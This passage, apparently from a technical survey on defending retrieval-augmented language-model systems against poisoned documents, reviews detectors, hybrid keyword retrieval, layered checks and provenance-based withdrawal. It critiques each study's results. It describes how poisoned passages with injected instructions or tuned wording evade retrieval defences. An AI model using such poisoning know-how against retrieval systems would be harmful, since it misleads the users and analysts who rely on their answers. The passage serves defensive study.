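The system raises an alarm when T is below 0.5. Suppose the detector rates poisoning as almost certain, with P at 0.9, while F is 0.8 and C is 0.7. T is then 0.59, so there is no alarm. Giri and colleagues noticed this problem and added a correction that lowers T when P exceeds 0.7. In this example, the correction reduces T to 0.43, which triggers the alarm.

They tested the agent on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, first with clean documents and then with 30% of them poisoned. Each run therefore had 85 clean cases and 15 poisoned ones. These are the results for a mixture of attacks with parts of the agent removed, converted from percentages into cases:

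| Version | Poisoned cases caught, of 15 | False alarms, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison detector alone | 8 | 2 |
| F and C without the detector | 2 | 3 |
| All three, without the correction | 2 | 0 |
| All three, with the correction | 6 | 0 |

The full agent caught fewer poisoned cases than its detector alone, but raised two fewer false alarms. That may be a sensible tradeoff, but it isn't what people usually expect from adding layers. Giri and colleagues did not remove the five signals one at a time, so it is unknown how much embedding distance contributed.

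The agent caught every document with an added instruction, about half of those with an added contradiction, a fifth of those with a misleading qualifier, and none with a swapped name or number. Deeper retrieval did not help. On a collection of 40 secure-coding rules, the agent caught 58% of the swaps, but the reported precision implies 17 false alarms in 68 clean cases. On FEVER, its accuracy was 73%, whereas labeling everything clean would have scored 85%.

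It also needs a different alarm threshold for each language model, because hedged wording lowers F even when the answer is correct. The checks add about 15 seconds per question, and the tests did not measure whether the model repeated the false claims.

### Fewer poisoned passages, fewer answers

*RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) applies layered checks to a system for security analysts who investigate cyberattacks. Its corpus has 300 threat-intelligence documents, 90 of them poisoned with misleading claims and embedded instructions. The system gives each new document a trust score based on its signature, format and source. It retrieves a shortlist by similarity, then ranks those documents by how well other credible documents support them. Before the model answers, fixed rules delete lines that look like instructions. If trust is low or the system detects a contradiction, an analyst has to approve any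 action.

With five passages per question, the median share of poisoned passages fell from about 60% to 40%, or from three to two. The ingestion layer evidently let in many of the poisoned documents. RAG-H rejects low-trust documents but stores medium-trust ones under a low-confidence label, so the model can still receive them.

The defended system gave fewer correct answers than the ordinary one on both the clean and the poisoned corpus. Ceraku attributes this to refusals, which the test counted as errors. Refusing can be the right choice for a security team, but the accuracy score doesn't separate refusals from false answers, so it doesn't measure how often the defence prevented a false answer. Ceraku concludes that the ingestion and retrieval layers together helped most, but reports no results with individual layers removed. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

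Attack success rates can hide damage too. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, each with and without a defence. It found that existing defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. Changing the criteria for success could also change which defence ranked best.

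### Adding keyword matching to retrieval

Another way to combine signals is to change how the system ranks documents. Thornton added BM25, a standard keyword score that gives more weight to rare words, to the vector search:

score = α × vector similarity + (1 − α) × keyword score

For each question, the program first rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1. Thornton tested α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the security posts, using the planted pairs described earlier. As before, an attack counts as an overall success only if harmless questions rarely retrieve the pair.

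| Attack tuned to | Retrieval | Corpus | Attacks | Retrieved both documents | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Vectors only | 67,941 posts | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Vectors and keywords | 67,941 posts | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Vectors and keywords | 2,000 posts | 25 | 100% | 20–44% |

Keyword matching stopped all 50 ordinary attacks at every setting, though with a sample this small, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Tuning had made the attack texts more similar to the question, but they still contained too few of its words.

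Thornton's test doesn't show whether adding keyword matching to vector search helps against attackers who target both. Thornton concludes that the combination still makes such attacks harder, but this compares the 38% of pairs retrieved with an overall success rate of 20–44%. Overall success rose from 6% to 20–44%. The smaller corpus probably helped the attacker, since the planted texts had fewer genuine posts to outrank, and Thornton did not run the stronger attack against vector search alone.

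Thornton's recommended setting, an α of 0.5 or less, is also questionable. The stronger attack succeeded 36% of the time at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3, compared with 20% at 0.7. All three settings stopped the ordinary attack, so 0.7 looks better on these figures.

Counting only pairs may also overstate how well the defence works. One document in each pair holds the harmful instructions, and Thornton did not test whether that document could mislead a model on its own. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts work individually and contain the whole question, so keyword matching might even rank them higher.

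### Withdrawing everything from one source

Some poisoned documents will get through any of these layers, so the operator needs a way to remove them once they are found. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) propose storing a signed provenance record for each chunk at ingestion, along with any detector verdicts. One index lists all the chunks from each source, and another maps each hash to its record.

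Suppose a customer reports that the retailer's chatbot promised 90 days. The retailer looks up the passages behind that answer, finds that one came from a partner's website, and confirms that somebody has taken over the site. It can then refuse new chunks from that site and withdraw the existing ones, including false passages that no customer has asked about yet.

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested withdrawal on 206 documents into which they had inserted three PoisonedRAG passages each:

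| Method | Chunks removed | Of which harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every affected document | 1,290 | 672 |
| Withdraw the attacker's source | 618 | 0 |

The zero follows from the set-up, because the researchers had assigned all the planted passages to a single attacker. It shows that the index works, but not that an operator could identify the right source. Finding and deleting 100 chunks from a corpus of 4.4 million took 43 microseconds with the index and about a fifth of a second without it. Both are fast enough in an emergency, so recording the source matters far more than the speedup. Neither time includes updating a real vector database and its caches.

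Each record is only 575 bytes and takes about 56 microseconds to sign. With one record per chunk, 100,000 documents of four chunks each need 230 megabytes of storage and about 22 seconds of signing time.

RAGtrap traced 99% of 500 poisoned passages to their source when the investigator had the exact stored text. It gives no answer when a passage also appears in the corpus under a harmless source, as the other five did. The share it traced fell to 69% when the researchers altered 30% of the passages, and to half when they altered 50%. An operator can avoid most of this loss by logging the identifier of every retrieved chunk, which leads back to the stored copy.

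If no such records exist, a language model can look for the responsible passages. In the same test, a method called RAGOrigin found nearly all the poisoned passages, with a false positive rate of 1%, taking 65 milliseconds each. But it identifies only individual passages and doesn't show what else the same source supplied.

The definition of a source determines what a withdrawal removes. The example record in the paper uses a website's domain name. If the retailer did that for its customer forum, withdrawing one attacker's posts would remove everyone else's too. Recording the account as well would avoid this, but an attacker with twenty accounts would then count as twenty sources. Withdrawing text also requires removing any summaries a model wrote from it, like the descriptions in He's system. RAGtrap does not cover direct edits to stored text, which still require hash checks.

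### Cheap and certain checks first

An operator can run the checks roughly in order of cost, starting with those that give a definite answer:

| Check | What the result establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source permission | Whether this source may supply this kind of document | Keeping the list current |
| Hash | Whether the bytes match the approved version | Reviewing honest updates |
| Signature | Whether an accepted key signed the document | Protecting and replacing keys |
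| Embedding distance | How unusual the document looks | False alarms |
| Quarantine | Whether a person finds the document acceptable | Staff time and delay |
| Retrieval monitoring | Which questions retrieve it and which answers change | Logs, test questions and more false alarms |
| Withdrawal | Nothing about truth, but it removes everything from a known bad source | A signed record for each chunk |

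An outsider's edit to the refund policy fails both the hash and signature checks, so most of the checking is finished by that point. The forum post passes the source check because customers are allowed to post there, and it has no approved hash, so the later checks have to assess it. Those checks can run in different orders, and a high-risk document might go to a human reviewer regardless of its embedding distance.

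A document should stay in quarantine until someone decides whether to admit it, because automatic release after three days would only delay a poisoned document. An attacker could fill the queue with hundreds of odd but harmless posts, so the retailer should limit how many each account can have waiting.

The number of alerts determines whether anyone will read them. For a daily scan of 100,000 harmless documents:

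| | False positive rate 0.01% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 10 | 100 |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Most detectors raise more false alarms than even the higher rate allows. CleanBase's average rate of 1.9% would produce 1,900 false alarms, and its results on large corpora showed how few of the flagged documents can then be poisoned. A strict threshold also lowers recall. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, Thornton's query-pattern score found only a sixth of the poisoned documents among the security posts.

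Hashes can reduce how much reviewers have to read. If the program stores each reviewer's decision with the document's hash, it doesn't have to repeat a distance alarm until the document or the baseline changes. With 1,000 new or changed documents a day, the 100 daily false alarms would fall to about one after the first scan. Retrieval monitoring needs a separate rule, because how a document is retrieved can change while its bytes stay the same. Legitimate updates to approved documents also need checking, but a valid signature from the legal team can clear most of them without adding to the reviewers' queue.
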